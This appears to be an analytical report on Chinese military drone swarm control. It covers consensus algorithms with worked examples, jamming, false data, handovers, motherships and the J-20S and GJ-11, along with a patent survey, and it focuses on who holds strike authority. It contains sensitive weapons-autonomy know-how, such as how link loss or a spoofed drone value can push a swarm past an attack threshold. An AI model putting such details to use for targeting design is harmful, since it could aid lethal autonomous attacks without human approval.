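When jamming cuts a swarm off from the ground, each drone may still be in contact with the drones closest to it. Consensus control relies on these short links. Each drone repeatedly compares a value, such as a heading or an estimate of a target, with the values its neighbors hold, and moves its own value toward theirs. If the network stays connected, all the drones arrive at the same value without any one of them collecting the data or giving orders. Because the swarm has no leader, losing a drone does not force the others to choose a successor.

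Dong Xiwang, Ren Zhang and their colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing have worked on this method for more than a decade. Their book *集群系统编队合围控制理论及应用* (roughly, "formation and containment control of swarm systems"), with a preface dated April 2024, sums up nearly 15 years of research. Two bodies under the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, helped fund it. According to the preface, the work has produced more than 100 journal papers and 30 patents, along with three wins in an air force drone competition. According to his university page, Dong is also deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society that issues technical standards.

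### The update rule

Engineers draw a swarm's communications as a graph, with the drones as points and the links as lines. The drones that a given drone can hear are its neighbors. The Beihang book introduces the basic rule through a 2004 paper by the control theorists Olfati-Saber and Murray. Drone i changes its value x_i at the rate u_i:

u_i = Σ w_ij · (x_j − x_i)

The sum runs over the neighbors j of drone i, and the weight w_ij sets how strongly drone j's value affects drone i's. Onboard software works in rounds, so in each round a drone takes the difference between each neighbor's value and its own, adds a fixed fraction of it to its own value, and sends out the result.

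The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Three drones fly in a line. Drone 2 can exchange messages with drones 1 and 3, which are too far apart to hear each other. All three have filmed the same object, and their software gives confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 that it is a missile launcher. Each drone adds a third of its difference from each neighbor:

- Drone 1: 0.9 + (0.5 − 0.9)/3 = 0.77
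- Drone 2: 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5)/3 + (0.4 − 0.5)/3 = 0.60
- Drone 3: 0.4 + (0.5 − 0.4)/3 = 0.43

| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The drones' values converge to 0.60, the average of the three starting values. Each link lowers one drone's value by as much as it raises the other's, so the total stays at 1.8. If the software counts an object as a launcher only at 0.70 or above, the swarm does not classify this one as a launcher.

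The fraction has to be small enough. If each drone added its full difference from each neighbor, drone 2 would go from 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.2, then 1.4, and the swings would keep growing.

### When a link breaks

Olfati-Saber and Murray proved that the rule works on a fixed network if messages can travel from every drone to every other, directly or through relays, and each drone's total influence on the others equals their total influence on it. A line of drones joined by two-way links with equal weights meets both conditions.

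Links in a real swarm drop out and return. In 2005 the control engineers Ren Wei and Randal Beard showed that drones can reach agreement without a constantly connected network, as long as the links that appear during each stretch of time, taken together, give at least one drone a path to all the others. Suppose drones 1 and 2 can talk only in odd rounds, and drones 2 and 3 only in even ones. After two rounds the values are 0.77, 0.56 and 0.48, which still add up to about 1.8 and are getting closer to 0.60.

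If a link breaks permanently, however, each part of the swarm settles on its own average. The next table shows what happens if drone 1 loses contact at different times.

| Drone 1 loses contact | Drone 1 keeps | Drones 2 and 3 settle near | Is drone 1 at 0.70 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 0.90 | 0.45 | Yes |
| After round 1 | 0.77 | 0.52 | Yes |
| After round 2 | 0.71 | 0.54 | Yes |
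| After round 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | No |
| Never | 0.60 | 0.60 | No |

The cameras recorded the same things in every row. If the software on drone 1 allows an attack at 0.70, its decision depends on whether the jamming starts before or after the third round, and the difference could be a fraction of a second. An officer who approved the 0.70 threshold before launch could not have predicted whether the drone would attack.

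If drone 1 regains contact, the three values converge on 0.60 again because the total is still 1.8, but that doesn't help if drone 1 has already attacked.

If the swarm loses drone 3 before the first round, drones 1 and 2 settle on exactly 0.70, so the decision depends on whether the programmer wrote "at least 0.70" or "more than 0.70".

The claim that a swarm without a leader has no single point of failure is true only if the network has spare links. In this example, if drone 2 crashes, drones 1 and 3 can no longer exchange messages, even though drone 2 is not a leader. A direct link between drones 1 and 3 would remove this weakness.

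### Formations and a reference to follow

To fly in formation, the drones have to agree on where the formation is while each keeps a different place in it. Each drone therefore stores an offset, h_i, measured here from the formation's center instead of from a leader. The value it shares is its position minus its offset, in effect its own estimate of where the center is:

u_i = Σ w_ij · [(x_j − h_j) − (x_i − h_i)]

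Suppose the three drones should fly 50 meters apart on a west-east line, with offsets of −50, 0 and 50 meters. They start at 0, 60 and 130 meters, so their estimates of the center are 50, 60 and 80. They settle on the average, 63.3, and line up at 13.3, 63.3 and 113.3 meters. Nobody chooses the center in advance, and it depends on where the drones start. *A Comprehensive Review of UAV Formation Control from a Mission-Driven Perspective* lists this sensitivity to starting conditions among the method's drawbacks.

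The Beihang book distinguishes formation control, which produces and holds the shape, from formation tracking, which also steers the formation. For tracking, at least one drone receives a reference, such as a leader's position or a planned route, and adds a term that pulls its estimate toward the reference. The other drones don't need to receive it. If only drone 1 is instructed to center the formation at 200 meters, drones 2 and 3 follow, because drone 1's value pulls on drone 2's, and drone 2's on drone 3's.

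One long-range link is then enough to steer the whole swarm, as in a leader-follower formation. A swarm built on consensus may still have a leader, because whoever supplies the reference decides where the swarm goes.

A real aircraft can't change its position or speed instantly, so most of the book deals with more realistic models. In a common version, the rule sets a drone's acceleration using its own velocity and its neighbors' positions. The offsets can also change over time, for example to rotate the formation around a target. The book gives conditions that determine which changing formations the aircraft can physically fly.

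The preface lists four sets of flight tests:

- Five quadrotors flew outdoors in a formation that changed shape over time.
- Four quadrotors held a changing formation while the links among them switched. The underlying proof sets a minimum time that each arrangement of links has to last before the next switch.
- Three quadrotors surrounded a fourth.
- Five quadrotors tested formation and containment together. In containment, followers stay inside the area that several leaders mark out.

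The preface also claims successful trials on fixed-wing drones, loitering munitions and ground vehicles. The loitering munitions claim matters most for targeting, but the preface gives no numbers or test conditions for it.

Later flight tests support the same conclusion. *Reference-Model-Guided Distributed MPC for UAV Swarm Formation Flying Under Switching Directed Graphs* (2026) uses model predictive control, in which a drone plans a short stretch ahead, flies the first part and plans again. "Directed" means that some links may work in only one direction. Four drones flew while their links changed, and they settled into each new formation after every switch. Three drones also flew through a forest, where the formation error stayed within limits as they swerved around obstacles. The largest test was a simulation of nine drones.

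These experiments tested flying, and the physical swarms were small. Two four-drone flights show that a formation can hold together while the communication links between drones change, but a network of four can split in only a few ways. The NUDT flights used 21 drones but relied on leaders within each group.

The Beihang book describes one use of containment in a missile attack. A few expensive missiles with good seekers (the sensors that find a target) lead many cheap ones, which the book compares to a sheepdog herding sheep. The leaders identify the edges of the area to attack, and the followers spread out inside it for a saturation attack. The followers do not judge individual objects, so the targeting decision consists of choosing the area and recognizing its edges. If a leader mistook the edge of a village for the edge of a base, the followers could not correct the mistake.

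### Beihang's architecture for cooperative decisions

*Architecture and key technologies of intelligent cooperative IOODA technology system* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) places this kind of control within a design for a whole swarm. The paper appeared online in September 2024 and in a 2025 issue of a Chinese aeronautics journal. Its premise, like that of consensus control, is that complex cooperation can come from each drone exchanging information with a limited number of neighbors.

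IOODA extends the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an American model of decision-making in combat. The added "I" stands for interaction, because a swarm must first build a network so its members can exchange data. Dong and colleagues name five supporting technologies: self-organizing interaction, cooperative perception, cooperative cognition, cooperative decision and planning, and cooperative guidance and control.

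The book compares similar functions to parts of the body. The last column of the table gives examples of values the drones might have to agree on.

| Function | Comparison in the book | Possible subject of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Nervous system | Which links to use |
| Perception and cognition | Eyes | What an object is and where it is |
| Decision and planning | Brain | Which drone does which task |
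| Control and guidance | Cerebellum and muscles | Formation, heading or time of arrival |

Researchers already study how weapons can agree on their time of arrival. Dong and colleagues, for example, cite a 2023 paper by members of their own group on "impact time consensus" against a moving target. The target is chosen before the weapons agree on when to strike.

The "brain" splits up the mission, assigns tasks and plans routes. As in the CETC institute's list of swarm capabilities, "decision" does not include approving a strike. One reason may be the way the book defines a swarm. It requires four traits:

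- **Autonomy:** the swarm can complete tasks without relying on people, a server or an outside central node.
- **Cooperation:** its members work together through local exchanges.
- **Scalability:** it copes with members joining or leaving.
- **Emergence:** the whole can do more than the sum of its members.

The book uses these traits to rule out centrally controlled drone light shows, even those with more than 5,000 aircraft. On a strict reading, a swarm would lack the first trait while it paused for an officer's approval.

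The Beihang group probably did not mean to settle who should approve attacks. The book covers only uncrewed systems and treats teams of people and drones as a separate kind, so a commander would be outside its subject. In the 2024 paper, Dong and colleagues cite several studies on assigning weapons to targets, but also one on human-in-the-loop threat assessment for an uncrewed underwater vehicle.

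### Agreement on a target and permission to attack

Researchers call bringing the drones' separate pictures of the battlefield into agreement "situation-awareness consensus." A review of bird-inspired swarms by He and colleagues cites two papers on it, by Gao and Li (2020) and Hai and colleagues (2023). In a simple version, each drone updates its estimate of an object whenever its camera gets a new view, and applies the consensus rule with its neighbors between views. A working system would have to share a list of objects with their positions and types, rather than the single number shared in the three-drone example.

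The drones also have to be sure they are referring to the same object. Suppose drone 1 sees a truck at one end of a village street and drone 3 sees a different truck 200 meters away. If the software treats them as one truck, the drones may agree on a position halfway between the two, where there is no truck.

Even when the drones are referring to the same object, whether they "agree" depends on the rule that combines their confidences. With the threshold fixed at 0.70, the original confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 give different answers under different rules.

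| Rule | Result | Launcher? |
|---|---|---|
| One drone at or above 0.70 is enough | Drone 1 is at 0.90 | Yes |
| Most drones must be at or above 0.70 | One drone out of three | No |
| The average must reach 0.70 | 0.60 | No |
| Combine the views as independent evidence | 0.86 | Yes |

The last rule multiplies odds. A confidence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, 0.5 is even odds, and 0.4 is 2 to 3. Multiplying them gives 6 to 1, or a confidence of 0.86, assuming the object was equally likely to be a launcher or something else before the drones observed it. This is the right way to combine independent evidence, whereas averaging counts the 0.5 as evidence against the 0.9. But if all three drones carry the same recognition software, trained on the same pictures, they may make the same mistake, and treating their estimates as independent would make the combined confidence too high.

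The choice of rule and threshold can therefore matter as much as what the cameras record. Even if the confidences are accurate, three in ten of the objects rated exactly 0.70 are not launchers. An engineer who lowers the threshold to 0.55 changes the answer under the averaging rule from no to yes with the same camera data. Whoever sets these numbers holds part of the targeting authority, and may be a programmer who will never see the target.

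A shared confidence of 0.95 that an object is a launcher would not authorize an attack. The figure does not account for whether people are standing next to the object, whether a commander wants to keep it under observation, or whether the rules of engagement allow a strike. The drones would run the same consensus calculation whether an operator or onboard software then approved the strike.

OODA Loop's *In the AI-Driven Conflict in Ukraine, Is the Swarm the Systems Design* (2023), a trade article, reports the argument that decentralized swarms avoid a single point of vulnerability but require people to give the swarm's algorithms more autonomy. People do have to delegate flying and task division, since nobody can approve every round of messages between the drones. They need not delegate strike decisions, because an operator needs only one working communication path to the swarm to approve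 or refuse an attack, and the drones can relay the request.

CICC's standard *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems*, issued in September 2025, calls for checking whether the units share the same picture and whether that picture matches the actual situation. The drones that agreed that a truck was halfway along the street would pass the first check and fail the second. The second check is much harder to carry out in combat, where the drones' own sensors may be the only source of information.

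### Slow agreement, delay and false data

*A Comprehensive Review of UAV Formation Control from a Mission-Driven Perspective* identifies the main strengths of consensus control as its solid theory, including proofs that the drones will converge, and its suitability for large formations. The method also tolerates changes in the links between drones, but it needs good communications, and the layout of the network limits how fast the drones agree.

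The limit on speed can be severe. In the line of three drones, the disagreement halves in about two rounds. In a line of 21 drones under the same rule, halving it can take about 93 rounds, or some 1,950 short messages. A ground station could collect all 21 confidences in 21 messages over its long link. If every drone could hear every other, one round would be enough, with each drone adding 1/21 of each difference. Consensus thus works best when the drones have many links, and a jammer will try to cut them.

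Groups with leaders, as in the NUDT flights, shorten the paths that messages have to travel but bring back leaders whose loss matters.

Delay can make a drone overshoot, because the drone is correcting toward old data. If two drones each correct at a rate w, and both the values they compare are τ seconds old, their disagreement dies out only if w · τ is less than π/4, or about 0.79. At a rate of 1 per second they can tolerate delays below about 0.79 seconds, and at 2 per second only half that. Faster correction therefore makes a swarm more sensitive to a slow network. The Beihang book covers delays that vary over time and differ between links, combined with uncertain links and outside disturbances. Under those conditions, its goal is "practical consensus", in which the values come within a known distance of one another without becoming equal.

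**False data.** Suppose a jammer stops drone 1 from receiving but not from sending. Its value stays at 0.9, while the values of drones 2 and 3 keep moving toward it. Drone 2's value passes 0.70 in the fourth round and drone 3's in the eighth, and both end up near 0.90, although the average of the evidence is 0.60. A drone with a faulty camera or under enemy control could have the same effect by repeating a false value.

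Discarding extreme values does little for drone 2, which has only two neighbors to compare, and it might exclude data from the one drone with a clear view. The problem is harder because uncompromised drones also disagree. Zhao and Tong list conflicting data from different types of sensors as a kind of interference that weakens swarms. Dong and colleagues cite a study of consensus-based estimation under stealthy attacks, in which an attacker tries to corrupt the data without triggering an alarm.

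**Split networks.** A designer can require a drone to stay in agreement with its neighbors for some time before it acts on a value. If drone 1 had to be within 0.05 of drone 2, it could act no earlier than the fourth round, when its value would be 0.65 and already below the threshold. The rule would also have to exclude drones with no neighbors, which would otherwise pass the test automatically. Requiring a majority of the original swarm, as in a leader election, gives further protection.

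Dong and colleagues also cite work on restoring broken network connections. Ding and colleagues review swarms that split and rejoin on purpose, where it is normal for each group to have its own average.

CICC's standard describes how units should operate before the repair. If communication fails partly or intermittently, they should fall back on local information, preset rules or negotiation among themselves, and synchronize quickly once the links return. A node that drops off the network entirely should be able to carry out its preset task using its stored knowledge and sensors.

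The standard covers uncrewed systems in general and does not specify who approves strikes. It provides for a terminal through which operators can monitor the system, give orders and intervene while the link works. Under the clause on disconnected nodes, drone 1, cut off with its estimate at 0.77, would continue its stored task. It would keep that mistaken estimate until it rejoined the others if the task was to search, but if the task was to attack any launcher rated 0.70 or above, it would attack based on the estimate.

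## Crewed lead aircraft and drone motherships

Drones that coordinate by consensus need no leader in the air, but small ones still have short range, weak radios and little computing power. A larger aircraft can carry them closer to the target, relay their messages and process their data. In crewed-uncrewed teaming, the crew of a fighter directs several drones. A mothership is a large aircraft that carries small drones and releases them in flight. Both the fighter and the mothership add a layer between the ground station and the drones, as in Scharre's hierarchical model. A fighter's crew could also judge a target from nearby, whereas China's best-known mothership, the Jiu Tian, has no crew.

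### Command by intervention

A fighter crew can't steer several drones by hand while also fighting. Under "command by intervention", the drones carry out most tasks themselves, and the crew supervises and steps in when something goes wrong or the plan changes. The Chinese scale classes this as human-on-the-loop control.

Supervising a strike in this way is different from approving it. Suppose six drones each nominate one target a minute, and a crew member needs 15 seconds to check each nomination. In ten minutes the drones make 60 nominations and the crew member checks 40. The other 20 wait if every attack needs approval, but if attacks go ahead unless someone objects, the drones can attack those targets without anyone having checked them.

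Jamming has a similar effect. A drone that needs approval can't attack once its link to the fighter fails, but one that may attack unless the crew objects has no way to distinguish a lack of objection from a failed radio. Designers can address this by having the fighter send a regular signal that the crew is still supervising, and by blocking attacks whenever the signal stops.

Crews can also combine the two methods, for example by intervening only occasionally in the drones' routes but approving every weapon release. The phrase "command by intervention" is therefore not enough to tell who holds targeting authority.

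### The two-seat J-20

The J-20S, a two-seat version of the J-20 stealth fighter, is the Chinese aircraft most closely tied to this idea. It debuted publicly at the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025. The pilot in front flies and fights, and the operator behind manages drones. 吳 (2026), in *中國全球首款雙座隱身戰機殲-20S擬指揮無人僚機改寫空戰*, a Taiwanese news report based on Chinese state media, says the operator supervises several autonomous drones by assigning them tasks instead of constantly controlling them by hand. For example, the operator might order them to search a stretch of coast and let them work out their own routes.

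On 1 November 2026, the commentator Wang Mingliang told CCTV that the rear-seat operator of the J-20S can manage drone formations, plan missions against targets on land and at sea, and help assign targets among several aircraft. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) reported his remarks in the Global Times. He is probably the air force professor of that name whom Ditter (2025), in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, quotes as calling a 2021 CETC launcher test an important step toward a "true swarm". If so, he is better informed than most commentators. However, he was describing the intended role of the second seat, and CCTV did not show a J-20S crew assigning a target to a drone. "Assign" could mean choosing targets or distributing targets that a headquarters had already approved.

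吳 lists several jobs for the drones, which fall into three divisions of labor. The table shows the steps each one implies.

| Drones' job | Who finds the target | Who assigns it | Who strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting ahead of the fighter | The drones | The rear-seat operator | The fighter |
| Precision strike | The drones, the fighter or another aircraft | The rear-seat operator | The drones |
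| Jamming or acting as decoys | The fighter or another aircraft | The rear-seat operator | The fighter |

When the fighter strikes, a person on board releases the weapon, even if software on a drone found the target. That person may have little information about the target, because a drone 100 kilometers ahead might send only a label and coordinates. If the drones strike instead, the final decision can be made in the cockpit or on the drone. The report's phrase "precision strike support" covers both possibilities, and it could also mean that a drone guides a missile fired by the fighter.

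The J-20S has reportedly started to enter service. 吳 adds that its value in combat will depend on reliable data links, the drones' autonomy and how well the air force has integrated the two. These factors also determine whether the rear-seat operator can check a target or only read a report about it.

### What the PLA has demonstrated

In demonstrations, people on the ground have made the decision to strike. During a December 2023 exercise, a drone found a target and sent its data to a control tower. The tower then ordered fighters to strike, and they carried out the attack.

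The drone could in principle have sent its data straight to the fighters, which would have been faster. Sending it through the tower let officers on the ground check the report against other information and refuse. The PLA practiced this procedure in one exercise, but it may use other procedures too.

The GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing drone, is the most likely partner for the J-20S. On 9 November 2026, CCTV released footage of the drone and an account of its first live-fire strike mission. According to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), two women from the air force's first group of self-trained female drone operators hit the target with their first shot. Operators control the whole flight from a mobile command cabin.

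UA.News' *China says GJ-11 drone carried out first strike mission*, a Ukrainian summary of coverage by the US defense site The War Zone, cites one operator, Shi Xiaoran, as saying that cloud hid the target at first. She flew another circuit, found it and released the weapon. This is better evidence of human control than the Atlas test because Shi held off when she couldn't see the target, whereas nobody in the Atlas test had a reason to hold back. The account also credits her with both finding the target and releasing the weapon.

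The War Zone questions CCTV's use of "first" because the GJ-11 has made test flights for years. CCTV may have meant the first use of a particular weapon or sensor.

There is less evidence of teaming. In *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, Newdick (2026) notes that Beijing is promoting both the strike and the drone's cooperation with J-16 and J-20 fighters. According to UA.News, the footage shows mission planning for flights with each type. China has not disclosed how autonomous the GJ-11 is or how it exchanges data with crewed aircraft. A joint flight doesn't require the fighter to command the drone, because the cabin could control the GJ-11 while the fighters flew beside it under their own orders.

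A newer wingman concept exists only as models. Fan and Liang (2026), in *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*, describe a pair of light fighters, one with a cockpit and one without, that the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC displayed in Zhuhai on 4 December. Military expert Fu Qianshao told them he knew of no precedent for building crewed and uncrewed versions of a current fighter on the same production line. If both versions carried similar weapons, losing the crewed aircraft would leave a drone physically able to make the same attacks, with nobody aboard to approve them.

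### Mothership warfare and data processing

PLA writers use "mothership warfare" for operations in which a large aircraft carries small drones toward the battle, releases them and supports them from farther back. Data processing also shifts from the small drones to the larger aircraft, which has more room and electrical power for computers.

The shift increases the demand on radio links. If 100 drones each sent video at one megabit per second, the mothership would have to receive 100 megabits per second, a thousand times what NUDT's long-range radio modems could carry. Drones could instead send one still picture of each object they find. But a 100-kilobyte picture takes eight seconds to send on such a modem, so if 100 drones shared one channel, pictures would soon be delayed. Designers therefore have to keep the mothership close enough for faster links or leave some recognition software on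 the drones.

Height makes the mothership useful as a relay. Two radios lose direct line of sight beyond about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in meters. An antenna on a 10-meter mast can reach a drone flying at 500 meters from up to about 105 kilometers away. From 15,000 meters, the ceiling reported for the Jiu Tian, a mothership could reach the same drone at nearly 600 kilometers and the mast at nearly 520. These are geometric limits, and a small drone's signal would usually become too weak to use at much shorter distances.

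A mothership can therefore support a swarm without commanding it. The next table separates four possible roles by what the drones would lose if an opponent shot the mothership down after it released them.

| Mothership's role | What it does after release | What the drones lose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Relay | Passes messages to and from the ground | Contact with people |
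| Processor | Identifies objects in the drones' data | Recognition, unless they have their own software |
| Commander | Assigns tasks and perhaps approves strikes | Orders, and perhaps permission to attack |

An aircraft can fill several of these roles at once. A processor narrows an officer's choices just as recognition software on the drones does.

CETC's 2020 tests included an early example of the carrier role. Ditter cites a report from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics that describes a helicopter releasing fixed-wing drones while hovering and while maneuvering. In Tate's account for Janes, the helicopter has no part in choosing targets.

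### The Jiu Tian

The Jiu Tian, which AVIC first showed in Zhuhai in November 2024, is the largest publicly known Chinese drone mothership. BGR's *China's First 'Flying Aircraft Carrier' Just Completed Its Test Flight* dates its maiden flight to December 2025 over Shaanxi Province, so reports of a flight test in June 2025, which CNA repeated, were probably premature. In October 2026, Soha's *Phát hiện láng giềng Việt Nam có loại máy bay*, a Vietnamese press summary, described the aircraft as still in testing and not yet in service.

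The aircraft's published figures include a maximum takeoff weight of 16 metric tons, a payload of 6 tons, 12 hours of endurance and a ferry range of 7,000 kilometers. If it used its whole payload for 100 drones, each could weigh at most 60 kilograms, including its share of the release equipment. That is more than enough for the 10-kilogram type in the Atlas family. The aircraft also has eight attachment points under its wings for heavier weapons, such as anti-ship missiles.

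At Atlas's rate of one drone every three seconds, a Jiu Tian would take about five minutes to release 100 drones. Its ferry range and endurance imply an average speed of roughly 580 kilometers an hour, so if it flew straight, it would spread the drones along some 48 kilometers. It would have to circle or release several at a time to start them close together. China has not published the Jiu Tian's release interval. VPK.name, a Russian defense-news site, said in early 2026 that a computer rendering had shown the aircraft's intended role, but a rendering is not evidence that the aircraft has released a swarm.

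The claim that the Jiu Tian will command its drones comes mainly from press descriptions. El Español's *Así es 'Jiutian', la nave nodriza autónoma de China* (2026) argues that the aircraft is a flying command center because it can release drones, but a truck can also release drones without commanding them. Soha likewise calls it an airborne command center that collects electronic data from a distance. BGR cites military experts who expect it to do reconnaissance and release its drones as soon as it finds a target. In that role it would detect targets, but someone else could still decide whether to attack.

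The Jiu Tian has no crew, so if it commanded a swarm, the commands would come from either software on board or a person on the ground. That person would need two working links, one to the mothership and one from the mothership to the drones. If each link worked 90 percent of the time and failed independently, both would work 81 percent of the time. If the first link failed, the drones could still receive signals from the mothership, but a person could no longer intervene.

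The loss of a mothership is easier to assess before it releases its drones, because shooting it down would destroy the whole swarm. More details may soon appear at the next Zhuhai airshow. The show runs from 7 to 13 December and has a separate zone for uncrewed equipment, according to Global Times' *16th Airshow China holds full-scale rehearsal with J-20A, J-35A in spotlight* (2026).

### When the lead aircraft turns back or is lost

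A fighter can hand over its drones before it turns back for fuel. Such handovers could be routine, because drones may stay in the air longer than the fighter that leads them. If a fighter could stay on station for two hours and its drones for six, three crews would have to take turns leading the drones, with two handovers.

In a safe handover, the new crew first checks that it can reach every drone. The old crew then sends the drones' tasks, the target list, and every approval and restriction in force. Once the new crew confirms that it has received these, the drones take orders only from the new crew.

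A cancellation can get lost while control of the drones passes from one crew to another. For example, the first crew approves an attack on a radar at 10:00, and at 10:01 headquarters tells that crew to cancel because there is a hospital next to the radar. If the drones switched to the second crew a moment earlier, the first crew can no longer stop them, and the second doesn't know that it should. The simplest protection is to void every approval the drones have not yet carried out and have the new crew approve each attack again, though the target may escape in the meantime.

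If an opponent shoots the fighter down, nobody sends the list. The drones first have to determine whether their leader is lost or only silent, a problem that small leader-follower formations share. Another J-20S, an early warning aircraft or a ground station might then take control. For a drone like the GJ-11, the ground cabin is the natural choice because operators there already fly it. By the same line-of-sight formula, a 10-meter mast can reach a drone at 10,000 meters from about 425 kilometers away. At 300 kilometers, a ground crew could reach a high-flying GJ-11 but not a small drone at 500 meters, unless it had a satellite link or a relay.

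The effect of losing the fighter depends on which aircraft was going to strike. If it was the fighter, the loss removes both the weapon and the person who would release it, and the scout drones can only keep reporting. If it was the drones, they still have the weapons, and the attack depends on whether they had permission to use them.

### Who could receive strike permission

Control of a drone and permission to attack with it can pass to different people. The NATO standard STANAG 4586 defines five levels of control, from receiving a drone's data indirectly to full control, including launch and landing. At the third level, one station operates the drone's payload, such as its camera, while another flies the drone. A J-20S crew could hold that level while the cabin kept the rest. The levels do not specify which commander may order a strike. Chinese engineers also write about transferring control,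 but the NUDT paper on repairing a jammed swarm covers only control of the network.

The clearest recent Chinese writing on delegating authority concerns human commanders. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) summarizes a series that the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, began in July. An October commentary proposed that a frontline unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow once the situation stabilizes. A unit that already has authority can keep fighting after it loses its headquarters. The commentary kept larger operations under centralized command.

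A November article by two Air Force Research Institute authors described how Ukrainian units are allowed to strike a target without asking again if it lies inside their assigned area and they were authorized beforehand. Because the article is about a foreign army, it does not show what a PLA pilot is allowed to do.

A similar rule could work for a J-20S. Before takeoff, an officer could allow the crew to attack air defense radars inside a marked area for one hour. If the order names the crew, the permission lapses when the crew is lost. If it names the formation, a second crew could take over the permission, but the drones could use it by themselves only if the software's designers had counted them as members of the formation.

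## Which architectures appear in Chinese patents

Atlas, the NUDT swarm, the J-20S and the Jiu Tian are well known because Chinese institutions chose to publicize them, so they may not be typical. Patents give a broader sample. In October 2023, Emilie Stewart of the China Aerospace Studies Institute published a survey of Chinese drone swarm inventions that sorted some of them by control architecture. By far the most common was consensus, in which drones reach agreement by exchanging messages. In April 2025, however, Stewart and a co-author, Chen, judged that the PLA's own development was probably at the stage of centralized coordination.

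### How Stewart built the survey

Stewart's search ran to March 2023 and returned 493 patent records, of which 371 met her criteria. She narrowed these to 160 live applications from the PLA or bodies linked to defense.

A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define what the applicant wants to stop others from copying. China's patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, often before deciding whether to grant a patent. An application stays live during examination, and a granted patent stays live as long as the owner pays the annual fees. Counting only live applications removes ideas their owners have given up, but it also overrepresents recent applications, because their owners have had less time to abandon them.

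Because of the 18-month delay, an application filed after September 2021 would have been public by March 2023 only if the applicant had asked for early publication. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made jamming a daily problem for small drones, began in February 2022, so the survey probably includes little of what Chinese inventors learned about jamming from that war.

Stewart also excluded secret defense patents, which China handles separately from ordinary ones. An invention that controls how a weapon receives permission to fire is more likely to be secret than one that keeps five drones in a V formation, so public patents probably underrepresent the inventions most informative about targeting authority.

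She did not judge whether the applications were valid either, so some in her sample may cover old ideas.

### What the inventors worked on

Among the inventions that Stewart sorted by Scharre's models, consensus was the most common, followed by hierarchical control. Centralized control was rare, and two inventions used emergent coordination, in which drones react to one another without sending direct messages. The survey's table and chart give different totals for command-and-control patents, so any percentage depends on the total used. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because consensus leads by a wide margin.

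The next table compares this ranking with the designs in earlier sections. The choice of model for each design is approximate.

| Design | Closest of Scharre's models | Frequency in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, for mission orders | Centralized | Rare |
| A J-20S crew directing drones | Hierarchical | Second |
| NUDT's 2019 swarm, for formation flight | Hierarchical, if leaders and followers count as layers | Second |
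| NUDT's 2019 swarm, for dividing tasks | Consensus | Most common |
| Beihang's formation control | Consensus | Most common |

NUDT's swarm appears twice because its drones follow leaders in flight but negotiate over tasks. To give each invention one label, an analyst must decide whether flight control or task allocation matters more. By that standard, the Beihang work is the most typical of what Chinese defense inventors try to patent, and Atlas is the least typical.

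Of the 160 applications, only seven (about 4 percent) concerned degraded conditions, such as failing communications, and only two (about 1 percent) were offensive. Seven is very few for a problem that determines what a swarm does without its commander, but it may be an undercount. A consensus rule that tolerates dropped links helps a jammed swarm even if its inventors describe it as a method for formation flight.

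The two offensive inventions are even weaker evidence of what the PLA intends. An applicant who invents a way to divide tasks among drones need not mention attack, because the claims cover the method whether the drones photograph a bridge or bomb it. Many of the inventions that do mention attack are probably kept secret.

### Patents on command structure

Individual patents can be hard to classify by architecture. Aerospace Times Feihong, a state-owned drone maker, holds a granted patent on planning missions for a swarm made up of sub-swarms. The patent, *A Mission Planning Method for Swarm Unmanned Aerial Vehicle System* (2022), criticizes an earlier scheme for ignoring the sub-swarms and the drones' combat capabilities. Its aim is to get the best combat effect from the swarm as a whole.

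An invented example illustrates why capabilities matter. Two sub-swarms have to attack a radar and a missile launcher, with these chances of success:

| | Radar | Launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-swarm 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sub-swarm 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sub-swarm 1 is more likely than sub-swarm 2 to destroy either target. If the planner gives it the radar, where its chance is highest, sub-swarm 2 has to take the launcher, and the swarm can expect to destroy 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 targets. Swapping them raises the expected total to 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. To find the better plan, the software needs both sub-swarms' chances against each target.

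That software could run in a ground vehicle (a centralized design), on a lead drone (hierarchical), or on every drone once they have exchanged their figures (consensus). All three would produce the same plan. In each case, the planner assigns a sub-swarm to attack the radar after someone has put the radar on the list.

*Unmanned aerial vehicle swarm formation cooperative control method*, a Chinese patent application, mixes architectures in a different way. The method divides the swarm into groups and connects the drones within each group in a mesh, a network in which drones can pass on one another's messages. The groups are not linked to each other, and one ground station manages all of them in access-point mode, as a Wi-Fi router serves several phones.

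The arrangement needs far fewer links, since three separate meshes of seven drones have 63 possible links in total, while a full mesh of 21 has 210 (21 × 20 / 2). But it makes the ground station the only path between groups. If the first group finds a launcher and only the second group carries munitions, the report has to pass through the ground station, where an operator could look at it and refuse. In NUDT's 2019 design, by contrast, the groups exchange some information directly.

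If an opponent destroyed the ground station, each group could still coordinate internally but couldn't share its findings with the others. Two armed groups with permission to attack might then both strike the same launcher while ignoring another. An analyst could classify this design as consensus because of the meshes or as centralized because of the ground station.

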